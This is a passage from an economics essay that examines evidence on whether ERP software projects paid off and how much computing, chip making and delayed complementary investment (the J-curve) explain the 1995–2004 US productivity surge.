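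Markus and colleagues concluded that success in one phase is only loosely related to success in the next. Their sponsor stood to benefit from the idea that companies can overcome a bad start, but the researchers also reported results unfavorable to vendors. One company cancelled its project after spending $70 million, and several returned to normal operation only by permanently adding staff.

A company can also abandon a successful system for reasons that have little to do with the software. An earlier case study by Larsen and Myers described a company that cut its accounting staff by 70% with an ERP system, then stopped using the system after merging with another company.

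Several of the 16 companies could not say whether they had benefited. Some had installed ERP for technical reasons such as Y2K and had set no business goals. Others had not measured their inventory or costs beforehand, so they had no baseline. In a survey, these companies would have to report no measured benefit, even if they had benefited.

### SAP's customers from 1986 to 1998

To find out whether companies gained from ERP on average, researchers need accounts from many firms, including some without it. Hitt and colleagues obtained SAP's American sales records for 1986 to 1998 and matched them with the accounts of publicly traded companies, about 350 of which had bought SAP's software. Wu, a co-author, was his university's liaison with SAP.

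To compare productivity, they estimated an equation of this form:

log(value added) = constant + a × log(capital) + b × log(labour) + c × adopter + controls for industry and year

Value added is a company's sales minus the materials it buys. "Adopter" equals 1 for SAP customers and 0 for other companies. c measures roughly how much more, in percentage terms, an adopter produced than a non-adopter in the same industry and year with the same capital and labour. This is the company-level version of TFP, which economists often call multifactor productivity.

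Adopters were 4.2% more productive by this measure, and 2.3% more productive when the researchers used total output and counted materials as another input. Among large companies, the gaps were 2.7% and 1.7% after the researchers adjusted for how many computers each company had. Adopters were also worth about 13% more on the stock market than similar companies, or 2.7% more among large companies after the same adjustment.

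These figures do not settle whether ERP usually failed, because they do not measure its effects. The "adopter" variable equals 1 in every year for a company that bought SAP's software at any time in the period, so a company that went live in 1997 counts as an adopter in 1987 too. Since most of the data come from before or during installation, Hitt and colleagues acknowledge that better-performing companies tended to buy ERP.

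Their other test is more useful. It looks only at adopters and compares their results before, during and after installation.

| | During installation, compared with before | After completion, compared with during | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity (value added) | +3.6% | −4.7% | −1.1% |
| Productivity (total output) | +2.4% | −1.7% | +0.7% |
| Stock-market value | +6.3% | +1.6% | +7.9% |

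By these estimates, productivity rose during installation and fell just after it, leaving companies about where they had started. None of the individual rises and falls in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so chance could easily explain any one of them. The fall after completion, of 6.9% or 2.9%, becomes significant when the researchers allow for computers.

Hitt and colleagues had expected productivity to drop during installation but found gains instead. They suggest that companies were already using parts of the system before they declared the project finished, or that early cost-cutting brought quick gains. But sales per employee rose by more than 20% during installation, and pre-tax profit relative to assets rose by about a fifth. These increases are too large for either explanation to be convincing. Companies often reorganised or cut costs at the same time,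 and the researchers could not separate those effects from the software's.

Companies that installed only the core manufacturing and finance modules were no more productive than non-adopters, while those that added human resources modules were about 8% more productive. Hitt and colleagues think the companies that added them may also have been investing in modern personnel practices.

The rise in market value suggests that investors expected gains later. The study's data end in 1998, too early to show whether investors were right, because many of the systems had only just gone live. The "after" column covers the period around completion, and on the average timetable benefits would begin about ten months later.

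### Purchase and go-live from 1998 to 2005

A company may buy ERP software because it is already doing well, in which case good results would accompany ERP even if the software did nothing. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, tried to determine whether this was the case, using a large vendor's records of 623 American customers between 1998 and 2005. The records included separate dates for when a customer bought the software and when it began using it, which could be years apart. Scientific-Atlanta, a maker of broadband equipment, bought its ERP system in December 1994 and did not have all of it running until January 1997.

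If success leads companies to buy ERP, they should already be doing well at purchase, whereas if using ERP improves results, the improvement should appear only after go-live. Aral and colleagues found no significant link between purchase and any of their eight financial measures. After go-live, labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, was about 7% higher, and companies sold stock faster and collected payments from customers sooner. Aral and colleagues concluded that ERP had caused the improvement.

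This is better evidence than a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters, but it has three problems. The first is that the estimate for purchase is imprecise. It is 0.9%, with a margin of error from about −8% to +10%, so companies could have been 7% ahead when they signed the contract, and the test might have missed it.

Some customers also bought ERP and never went live, so the comparison is partly between companies that could finish a difficult project and companies that could not. A well-managed company is more likely to finish, and would probably have had higher sales per employee even without ERP.

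Finally, the equations control for industry and year but not for lasting differences between companies, such as the quality of their managers. The earlier SAP study has the same weakness. Comparing each company only with its own past would have removed these differences, but could not have separated the effect of the software from that of a reorganisation in the same year.

The estimates differ in a later draft with the same title, in which Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2007) report a 10% gain in sales per employee after go-live. They list 698 companies instead of 623, but both versions use 4,135 observations for this estimate, so the difference probably comes from the analysis rather than extra data. The later estimate for purchase is more precise, with a margin of error from about −6% to +4%, which makes it less likely that the buyers were already ahead. Aral and colleagues also find profits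 about 12% lower around the time of purchase, which they attribute to the cost of the software.

### The less favourable results

Other results in the 2006 study are much less encouraging for anyone who cites ERP as a success. The middle column below shows the estimates for companies with a live ERP system. The last column shows the same estimates after Aral and colleagues accounted for two later kinds of software: supply-chain systems, which coordinate orders and deliveries with suppliers, and customer-management systems, which track sales and customers.

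| Measure | ERP considered alone | ERP, allowing for later software |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per employee | +6.9% | −5.5% (weak evidence) |
| Speed of selling stock | +14.3% | +10.0% |
| Sales relative to assets | +15.5% | +13.4% |
| Pre-tax profit relative to assets | −4.3% (not significant) | −9.7% |
| Profit margin | −7.2% (not significant) | −10.7% |
| Output for given capital, labour and materials | −0.2% (not significant) | −4.1% |

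Even the middle column shows no significant gain in profit. The last row, which comes from a production function, an equation like the one Hitt and colleagues used, shows no gain either. Companies with ERP had higher sales per employee, but they did not produce measurably more from the same capital, labour and materials.

Both findings can be true. A manufacturer with 1,000 employees and annual sales of $200 million might close a workshop with 65 employees and buy the same parts from a supplier. Its sales per employee would rise by 7%, from $200,000 to about $214,000, but it would spend more on materials. If the supplier needs 65 people to make the parts, the same number of people are producing the same output as before. There is no proof that ERP customers did this on a large scale, but a rise in sales per employee is not necessarily a gain for the economy.

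The negative figures in the last column do not necessarily mean that ERP did harm. Every company in the data with the later software already had ERP, so controlling for that software separates companies that stopped at ERP from those that went on to buy more. Aral and colleagues compared both groups with customers that had no live system. Sales per employee were about 7% lower at companies that stopped at ERP and more than 30% higher at those that bought more. The production function showed a similar split, with output about 5% lower for companies with only ERP and 8% to 11% higher for those with more.

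Aral and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that companies bought the later software if ERP had worked for them, which they call a virtuous cycle. Consistent with this, companies already had higher sales per employee when they bought supply-chain software, but not when they bought ERP.

A simpler explanation is that well-run companies installed ERP successfully, bought more software and would have pulled ahead anyway. Software alone is unlikely to have caused a difference of more than 30%, so good management probably accounts for some of it. The companies that pulled ahead had no estimated advantage when they bought ERP, which counts against this explanation, but the estimate is imprecise, so the evidence is limited.

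On either explanation, the 7% average combines two very different groups. The companies that stopped at ERP had lower sales per employee and lower profit relative to assets than customers without a live system. A survey could therefore have found many disappointed companies even though the average was positive.

Aral and colleagues also tested whether the benefits of ERP arrived late. They found no significant gain in sales per employee or in production-function estimates one, two or three years after go-live. The test was not very precise because it had to divide any effect between several years, but the results do not support the idea that companies only had to wait a little longer for the gains.

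### Better operations without higher profits

The most consistent improvements after the software went live were in operations. Companies sold their stock faster and needed fewer assets for each dollar of sales. Aral and colleagues found this whether or not they controlled for later software. These improvements may barely affect profit.

A hypothetical company sells goods that cost it $500 million a year, keeps $100 million of stock and makes a pre-tax profit of $50 million. It spends $15 million on ERP and sells its stock 15% faster, so it needs only $87 million of stock. This frees $13 million in cash, almost enough to pay for the system, but that cash isn't profit. Profit rises only because the company spends less on storing and financing stock. If those costs are 10% of the stock's value, the company saves $1.3 million a year, which would raise its profit by 2.6%, but maintaining the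 software could easily cost as much.

The statistical test would probably also miss a gain of this size. For profit relative to assets after go-live, the margin of error runs from about −13% to +5%, so the data are compatible with a modest gain, no change or a substantial loss. The profit estimates also use about a thousand fewer observations than the estimate for sales per employee, probably because the method uses logarithms, which are undefined for losses. If so, the profit estimates leave out the years when companies lost money.

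Other evidence on profit is mixed. A study by Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman, cited by Aral and colleagues, found some improvement in profitability at companies that had announced ERP projects, but no gain in stock-market value. This is almost the reverse of what Hitt and colleagues found just after projects were completed.

A survey that counted only higher profits as success would therefore have recorded the hypothetical company as a failure, although its warehouses were running better. It would also have recorded Company N as a failure, correctly, because Company N lost business permanently. The accounts do not show which of the two the average ERP customer more closely resembled. The savings may have been spent on consultants and maintenance, leaving little net gain for anyone. Or competition may have forced companies to pass the savings on through lower prices, which would have benefited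 their customers and left the companies' profits unchanged.

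## The productivity surge of 1995 to 2004 and its causes

When Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, American output per hour had been growing slowly for 14 years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, output per hour in private businesses outside farming grew by nearly 3% a year between 1948 and 1973. Growth then fell to 1.1% a year between 1973 and 1981, before rising to 1.7% between 1981 and 1997. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years if it grows at 3% a year, but takes about 47 years at 1.5%.

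If competition forced companies that bought ERP systems to pass their savings on to customers, the gain should appear in these productivity figures even though it is missing from company profits. Statisticians adjust sales for price changes, so they record the same output from fewer hours.

### Growth before, during and after the surge

The table below mainly uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series, as revised in December 2025. That series starts in 1987, so the first two rows use older data. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) calculated the rate for 1973 to 1995 in *Explaining a Productive Decade*.

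| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.9% |
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.1% |
| 2004–2019 | 1.6% |
| 2019–2024 | 2.2% |

The pandemic distorted the figures in the last row, but Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), also finds growth of about 2.2% a year from mid-2022 onwards.

The surge returned productivity growth to the pace of the 1950s and 1960s for nine years. By 2004, output per hour was about 15% higher than it would have been if the growth rate of 1987 to 1995 had continued.

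Productivity also grew faster in the second half of the surge, at about 3.5% a year from 2000 to 2004 compared with 2.8% from 1995 to 2000. Between the two periods, technology shares collapsed, the economy entered a recession and companies cut IT spending sharply. Heavy computer purchases by companies are therefore a much better explanation for the first half than for the second.

Economists could not see the surge clearly when it began. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a statistical model to data ending in 1997 and finds that the estimated probability of having entered a high-growth period was rising but still far short of certainty. The model uses revised figures, which show the acceleration more clearly than those available at the time.

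### Growth accounting

To find out where the extra growth came from, economists split it into three parts:

labour productivity growth = capital deepening + improvement in labour quality + TFP growth

Capital deepening means workers have more equipment, like the bakery's extra oven. Economists calculate it for each type of capital by multiplying the growth in that capital per hour worked by its share of income. Labour quality improves when the workforce becomes better educated or more experienced. TFP growth is the rest of productivity growth.

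This arithmetic is one answer to Solow. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that the apparent puzzle came from unrealistic expectations, because computers were still a small part of the country's capital. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) reports that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year from 1991 to 1995, but hardware earned only 1.4% of income. Multiplying the two shows that hardware added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to output growth. In the second half of the decade, companies bought computers much faster, and the contribution rose to about 0.6 points.

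Economists can't observe what a company's computers earn, so they have to estimate the income share. Oliner and Sichel assume that every type of capital earns the same net return, since a company would otherwise move its money to whatever paid better. In 1997 that return was about 4%. Personal computers also lost about 30% a year to depreciation and another 34% to falling prices, so a dollar's worth of computers had to earn 68 cents a year to be worth owning.

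Growth accounting therefore credits computers and software with what their buyers needed them to earn, which may be more than they did earn. Suppose a company spends $15 million on software that never works. The statistics record $15 million of extra capital, and the method credits that capital with a normal return. Since the company's output hasn't risen, its TFP comes out lower by the amount of that return. The total is correct, but the split between software and TFP is wrong. A large "contribution from software" shows that companies bought a lot of software, but it can't show that the projects succeeded.

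### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise national productivity in two ways. A chip maker's engineers may get more computing power out of the same factory and staff, which raises TFP in chip making. Or an insurance company may buy new computers containing those chips for its clerks, which is capital deepening. Only the insurance company's gain depends on whether business software works, because the chip counts as output even if the computer runs an ERP system that the company later abandons.

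Oliner and Sichel compared 1991–95 with 1996–99 and found that growth in output per hour had risen by about one percentage point. Greater use of hardware, software and communications equipment accounted for nearly half a point, and more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them accounted for another quarter. These two sources made up about two-thirds of the acceleration. Faster growth in total factor productivity elsewhere in the economy made up most of the rest.

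Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, using a framework Jorgenson had developed over many years, estimated a smaller contribution from the use of computers. Oliner and Sichel report that Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate for hardware was 0.36 points a year from 1996 to 1998, about three-fifths of Oliner and Sichel's own figure. The gap arises mainly because Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of homes and household goods as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the whole, and assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Even in Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimates, the contribution was about double its average for 1974 to 1995.

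Other estimates for hardware ranged from more than 0.8 points to less than zero. Michael Kiley produced the negative estimate by assuming that installing computers disrupts a company's normal work. Investment was growing so fast that, in his model, this disruption outweighed everything the existing computers produced. Oliner and Sichel thought he had overstated the effect, because his model implies that training and maintenance costs drop sharply once the investment boom ends, while in practice old computer systems also need a lot of maintenance.

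By 2007 Oliner and Sichel were working with Stiroh and had data for a whole decade. The figures below are in percentage points of annual growth, and the totals are slightly off in places because of rounding.

| Source of growth in output per hour | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of IT (capital deepening) | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| *of which software* | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Other equipment and buildings | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
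| Labour quality | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| TFP in making IT | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| *of which chips* | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| TFP in all other industries | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Business cycle and disruption from new equipment | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Total | 1.47 | 2.51 | 2.86 |

Productivity growth rose by 1.04 percentage points after 1995. Making IT contributed 0.47 points and using it contributed 0.63. Together these slightly exceed the total increase because the contribution from other equipment and buildings fell. Chips accounted for 0.36 points, or about a third of the increase.

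Oliner and colleagues had no direct measure of how efficiently factories made chips, so they inferred it from how fast chip prices fell relative to the cost of making them. Prices fell unusually fast after 1995, partly because new generations of chips began to arrive every two years instead of every three. But chip makers also seem to have accepted thinner margins between 1995 and 2001, which lowered prices without making production more efficient. The true contribution of chip making was therefore probably somewhat smaller than they estimated.

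### Which industries accelerated

If using IT raised productivity, productivity growth should have accelerated more in industries that used a lot of it than in the rest. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, compared industries and found this pattern. The acceleration was widespread and closely linked to investment in IT, both in the industries that made the equipment and in heavy users such as wholesale and retail trade.

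This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the assumption that computers earn a normal return. But industries that bought a lot of computers, like companies that bought ERP, may have been changing in other ways at the same time, and those changes may have caused most of the productivity gains.

*US Productivity Growth 1995-2000* (2001), a report from the consulting firm McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, traced most of the acceleration to a few sectors, with wholesale trade contributing the most. Solow chaired the report's advisory committee. The institute gave much of the credit to competition and better management, with IT as one of the tools managers used.

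A productivity acceleration can be widespread even if a few sectors account for all of the net gain. Suppose an economy has ten industries of equal size, and productivity growth rises by 5 percentage points in two of them, rises by 0.6 points in five, and falls by 1 point in three. Average growth then rises by 1 point. Seven of the ten industries have accelerated, but the top two account for the entire net gain because the changes in the other eight cancel out.

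Retail is McKinsey's best-known case. Wal-Mart ran its warehouses and purchasing more efficiently than other chains and used electronic data interchange, in which a retailer's computers exchange orders and other records directly with its suppliers' computers. Rivals that were losing customers to Wal-Mart copied these methods. An article in McKinsey Quarterly reports that the rivals' productivity rose 28% between 1995 and 1999, or more than 6% a year. Wal-Mart's rose another 22% over the same years.

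Online shopping contributed almost nothing to the productivity surge. It made up 0.9% of retail sales in 2000, and McKinsey estimated that it added less than 0.01 percentage points to a national acceleration in productivity growth of 1.33 points. The gains in retail came from warehouses, although the internet was the technology that most excited investors at the time.

Wal-Mart's own part in the national figures was small. *Wal-Mart innovation and productivity* (Freeman, Nakamura and colleagues, 2011) summarises McKinsey's study as attributing a quarter of American productivity growth to retail and almost a sixth (16%) of that quarter to Wal-Mart, or about 4% of the total. In its own summary, the McKinsey Global Institute is more cautious, attributing the 16% to all general-merchandise shops and saying that Wal-Mart caused most of it, directly or by putting pressure on others.

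It is hard to credit either software or management alone in this case. Nobody could have run those warehouses in the same way without computers. But the technology was already on sale, and the other chains would have had less reason to adopt it without Wal-Mart.

Europe's record also suggests that buying the technology was not enough. Until the 1990s, productivity grew faster in the largest European economies than in the United States, mostly because they were catching up. In the late 1990s US productivity grew faster, more because of gains in distributing goods than in making them. European companies could buy the same computers, and SAP, a major vendor of ERP software, is German. They may have installed less software or installed it later, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ERP. But if business software automatically produced a productivity surge, Europe should have had one too.

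### Gordon's doubts

The economist Robert Gordon was the most prominent sceptic. In 1999 he argued that better production of computer hardware, not the use of computers, explained the entire acceleration once he had allowed for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices.

Gordon and his opponents roughly agreed on how much computer makers added to the surge. Oliner and Sichel report the figures Gordon recalculated after the national accounts were revised in October 1999. Output per hour in computer manufacturing grew by 25.1% a year before the surge, when computers made up 0.9% of business output, and by 35.1% a year during it, when they made up 1.5%. The industry's contribution to national productivity growth therefore rose from about 0.23 percentage points a year to 0.53, an increase of 0.3. Oliner and Sichel's own estimate of the increase was 0.26.

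They disagreed about the rest of the surge. In a boom, companies work their staff and machines harder, so output per hour rises for a while and then falls back. Gordon thought this explained all of the surge that did not come from computer makers.

Later data did not support his explanation. It implied that productivity growth would collapse when the boom ended, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity growth* figures show that productivity rose 2.7% in the recession year of 2001 and 4.3% in 2002. Oliner and colleagues also estimated the boom's effect directly, and found that working people and machines harder added about 0.16 percentage points to the acceleration of the late 1990s, while the disruption from installing so much new equipment subtracted about 0.15.

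The strong growth after 2000 was just as hard to attribute to IT, because companies were by then spending less on it. The contribution from making and using IT fell by 0.72 points, while TFP growth in all other industries rose by 0.81. In 2003, Gordon proposed a new explanation, that companies had responded to falling profits by cutting costs and getting more work out of fewer people.

Oliner and colleagues found some support for this. The industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the following years. Across industries, IT investment was correlated with faster productivity growth in the 1990s, but not after 2000. Total factor productivity (TFP) is a residual, however, so the accounting can't show what caused it to rise.

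### How the surge ended

Output per hour grew by 2.9% in 2004, 2.2% in 2005 and 1.1% in 2006. The surge was therefore over before the financial crisis of 2008, which often gets the blame for the slow growth of the following decade. Most of the decline was in TFP:

| Points of growth a year | 1997–2005 | 2005–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Labour quality | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| TFP | 1.7 | 0.4 |
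| Labour productivity | 3.3 | 1.4 |

These Bureau of Labor Statistics figures predate the agency's latest revisions and use slightly different dates from the first table, but they show the same rise and fall.

Economists did not expect productivity growth to fall so far. In early 2007, Oliner and colleagues estimated the underlying trend at about 2.25% a year, with an error range of 1.25% to 3.25%. The actual rate from 2007 to 2019 was 1.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). That is within their range but about the same as the rate before 1995.

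Growth may have slowed partly because many of the gains could happen only once. A retailer that reorganises its warehouses can raise its output per hour by 28% and keep that gain without any further growth. Oliner and colleagues expected the gains from cost-cutting to be one-off for this reason, since a company can lay off unneeded staff only once. If most improvements in the surge were similar, growth was fast only while the new methods were spreading, and its end does not mean that they had stopped working.

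A different explanation involves chip making. Its contribution had already halved after 2000, from 0.45 points to 0.23, and other industries took time to run out of improvements of their own. Both explanations could be true, and the national figures don't show how much weight each deserves.

### How much of the surge ERP could explain

The argument from precedent holds only if software with a high failure rate caused the surge, and its main example is ERP. ERP arrived too late to have started the surge. A typical installation began to produce benefits after 31 months, so a company had to begin by the middle of 1993 to see them by January 1996. Many companies began years later, in the Y2K rush. A project that started in January 1997 would, on average, have begun to produce benefits in August 1999, and by then national productivity growth had already risen from 1.1% in 1995 to 3.1% in 1998.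 Early adopters may have contributed a little, as may the productivity gains that Hitt, Wu and Zhou observed during installation, if those gains were not due to chance.

In the growth accounts, software capital deepening makes up a fifth of the late-1990s acceleration in productivity. Its contribution rose by 0.21 percentage points a year, from 0.13 to 0.34. This includes all business software, such as office programs, databases and programs companies wrote for themselves, so ERP's contribution must have been smaller.

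Software that worked better than its buyers needed it to would also have raised TFP. TFP growth outside the IT industries rose by 0.21 points in the late 1990s. Attributing all of that increase to software would double software's share to about 40%, but would attribute none of it to Wal-Mart's managers or to any other improvement in how companies worked. Some hardware also belongs in the calculation because ERP systems need servers, though companies bought hardware for many other purposes.

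After 2000 the accounts put hardly any limit on how much ERP could have contributed, because so much of the growth was unexplained TFP. The timing also fits ERP much better, since the systems that companies rushed to install in the late 1990s should by then have been producing gains. *Explaining a Productive Decade* mentions the possibility of delayed gains from IT in general, and *Information and communications technology as a general-purpose technology* argues for it. On this theory, companies that invest in IT first divert resources to reorganising and learning, which may even lower their TFP, and the gains come much later. The second paper finds that the record of American industries is consistent with the theory.

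The evidence on ERP itself is less encouraging. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu found no significant delayed gains, though their test was rather imprecise. Their main result, a gain of about 7% in sales per employee, can be used to estimate roughly how much ERP contributed to the surge. Suppose that companies producing 40% of all business output installed ERP between 1995 and 2004, and that each raised its output per hour by the full 7%. National output per hour would have risen by 2.8%. The surge raised it by about 15%, so ERP would explain a little under a fifth of the surge. If the companies produced 20% of output, ERP would explain less than a tenth.

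Both answers are probably too high, because the 7% came with no gain in output for given capital, labour and materials. But the calculation leaves out companies that never bought ERP but had to improve because a competitor had done so, as the retail chains did when they copied Wal-Mart. Nobody has measured that effect for ERP, and it could be large in some industries.

The argument from precedent is right that software projects often went badly in the mid-1990s and that a surge in productivity followed. But about a third of the acceleration in the late 1990s came from chip factories, whose efficiency did not depend on whether their customers' software projects succeeded. Much of the rest came from other uses of computers and from companies copying better-run competitors. ERP may have contributed a modest share, mostly towards the end, so the claim that it "went on to cause a surge in productivity"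 is too strong.

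## Why gains can arrive late: complementary investment and the J-curve

ERP could have contributed more to the surge of 1995 to 2004 if its gains came years after companies installed it. Some economists expect such delays with any general-purpose technology, because companies must make complementary investments in redesigned work, training and data before they see gains.

Suppose an insurance company buys software that reads claim forms. Employees have to decide which claims the software may settle alone, learn to deal with the exceptions, and correct old records in which the same customer appears under three spellings. They would otherwise have been settling claims, so at first the company settles fewer.

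A company that pays $1 million for a five-year software licence records an asset. If it pays its staff $3 million to redesign its claims department, it records only an expense, even if the new arrangement will be useful for five years. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, points out that if the same employees had built an office, the accounts would have counted it as output.

Productivity figures are too low during the redesign because statisticians count the employees' hours but not the asset they are building. Later the figures are too high because the asset raises output, but statisticians don't count it as an input. There is also a real delay, apart from the measurement error, because the company can't benefit from the new arrangement until it is finished.

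Unrecorded spending can be large. Consultants, training and internal staff made up about 70% of the cost of a typical ERP installation, though accountants may have recorded some of the consultants' work as software. David (2000) writes in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. But much of that money pays for support that keeps the machine running and leaves no asset behind, so not all unrecorded spending is investment.

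### Factory electrification from 1881 to 1929

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared computers with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. He found a similar delay in American factories a century earlier.

A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine. According to an article on the History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine and connected the machines to it with belts that all ran at the same speed. The engine's position largely determined where each machine could stand.

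Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881. At the end of the 1880s, electric motors still supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing. Their share was about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and it did not pass 50% until the 1920s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that only 3% of homes had electric lighting at the turn of the century.

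Many factories first used electricity in a system called group drive, in which electric motors turned the old shafts and belts. Owners paid for new motors but kept the old factory layout. Under the later system, unit drive, each machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, redesign the building and arrange the machines to suit the work. David found that the spread of unit drive was strongly associated with a surge in manufacturing TFP between 1919 and 1929, almost 40 years after Edison's first stations.

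Factory owners were also waiting for the electricity supply to improve. By David's account, the main components of a universal supply were in place only around 1902. The real price of power fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. An owner who stayed with steam in 1895 may have been right that electricity was still too expensive. So perhaps half of the 40 years went into completing the technology, and the rest into rebuilding factories around it.

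A reader commenting on Syverson's essay objects that David's history shows a threshold rather than a gradual build-up, because a factory gained nothing until its owner had scrapped the old system and rebuilt. This seems roughly right for a single factory, but national figures would still rise gradually because owners rebuilt in different years. If AI works the same way, a company halfway through its redesign may not have gained anything yet.

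Critics of David's comparison said that computers were spreading much faster than electric motors had. David replied that motors driving individual machines had increased their share of factory power by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and that computers had increased their share of the services of business equipment by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. He warned that such matches are probably coincidences.

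He made only the weak form of the argument from precedent. He thought the history justified saying, in 1990, that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but he denied that it predicted a surge. Gains from a new technology were "neither assured" nor safe from the cost of "blind alleys", by which he meant methods that companies try and eventually abandon.

### A two-year example

A firm has 100 workers, and each makes one unit of output a year. In the first year, five of them stop their usual work to build a new ordering system. In the second year, they return to their usual jobs, and the system lets the firm make eight extra units. The system wears out at the end of that year.

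| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| Unrecorded asset built | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Recorded input (workers) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrecorded input (system used up) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Measured productivity, which is recorded output divided by recorded input, falls by 5% in year 1 and then rises by almost 14% in year 2. True productivity also counts the system, as an output in the year the workers build it and as an input in the year they use it. It is (95 + 5) ÷ 100 = 1.00 in year 1 and 108 ÷ (100 + 5) ≈ 1.03 in year 2, so the firm's real improvement is only about 3%.

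These figures ignore interest and value the system at the five units it cost. Valuing it at the eight units it will earn would put all of the 3% improvement in year 1, when the workers built the system. With either valuation, measured productivity is too low in year 1 and too high in year 2.

### The J-curve equation

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, apply this reasoning to whole economies. They named the pattern after the letter J, because the error in measured productivity first dips below zero and then climbs above it. For a single type of capital, such as software, their equation is:

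true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g(I) − g(K))

- I is the amount of software that companies buy in a year and z is its price, so zI is their recorded spending on it.
- Y is the economy's recorded output, so zI/Y is the share of output that companies spend on software.
- λ (lambda) is the value of one unit of software once it is installed, including the training and redesigned work that come with it. If λ/z is 10, each dollar spent on software comes with $9 of unrecorded investment.
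- g(I) is the growth rate of investment in software.
- g(K) is the growth rate of the capital already installed.

With several types of capital, the total error is the sum of the errors for each.

Suppose λ/z is 10 and companies spend 2% of output on software. The first two terms multiply to 9 × 0.02 = 0.18. If investment grows by 8% a year and installed capital by 3%, the official figures understate TFP growth by 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 percentage points. If investment growth then slows to 1% while capital still grows by 3%, they overstate it by 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 points. Companies are still investing heavily at that stage, but the assets they built earlier now affect measured growth more than the ones they are building.

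A technology can need a lot of complementary investment without producing a J-curve, because the error in measured TFP growth disappears when investment and installed capital grow at the same rate. Research and development roughly fits this case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that each dollar of research capital is associated with two to three dollars of market value, so the unrecorded investment is large. But companies have increased their research spending steadily for decades, and correcting for the unrecorded investment barely changes TFP growth.

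### Estimates from share prices

Researchers infer the value of unrecorded assets from share prices. Suppose investors value a company at $10 more for each extra dollar of computers it owns. Researchers attribute the other $9 to the trained staff and reorganised work that the computers need to be valuable. If the computers were worth that much by themselves, rivals could make money just by buying more of them.

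*The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments* (Brynjolfsson and Yang) used eight years of data on more than 1,000 American companies and found that an extra dollar of computers was associated with up to $10 of extra market value. Other types of capital showed no similar pattern. *Intangible Assets* (Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson, 2002) found as much as $11.80, though the margin of error is wide, from about $4 to $20. It also found that investors put an especially high value on companies that combined computers with certain organisational practices, as one would expect if the practices and the computers depend on each other. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) suggests that the true stock of capital associated with computers may be five or more times the recorded one.

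As with ERP, firms that were already successful or well managed may have been more likely to buy computers. The 2002 study tried to control for the effect of success on computer purchases, and its results generally became stronger. Controlling for the quality of management is harder.

The method also depends on investors valuing companies correctly. In a stock-market bubble, overpriced shares would look like valuable hidden assets. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the value of research capital separately for each year, it varied substantially with the general level of share prices. A company's trained staff and procedures do not become much more or less useful every time the market moves, so the method must partly measure investors' mood.

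### Corrections to American productivity

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson lacked the company-level software data needed to estimate λ/z directly. They assumed a value of 10, based on the 2002 estimate for computers, and applied it to national investment figures. Their correction for software therefore depends on both the theory and the assumed value being right, so it can't be used as evidence for either.

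In the 2018 version, correcting for research, software and hardware raised the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 22%, mostly because of software. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), the journal version of the same paper, puts the correction for software and hardware at 15.9%. Syverson (2022), in slides also called *The Productivity J-Curve*, gives 12.4% for software and 3.7% for hardware. Even the lower total implies trillions of dollars of unrecorded investment, but the estimate fell by more than a quarter between drafts, so it is not very precise.

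The 2018 estimates do not support a common account of the history of computing, in which Solow's flat productivity figures are the dip of a J-curve and the surge of 1995 to 2004 is the rise.

| TFP growth per year | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63% | 2.53% |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40% | 0.85% |
| Slowdown | 1.23 points | 1.68 points |

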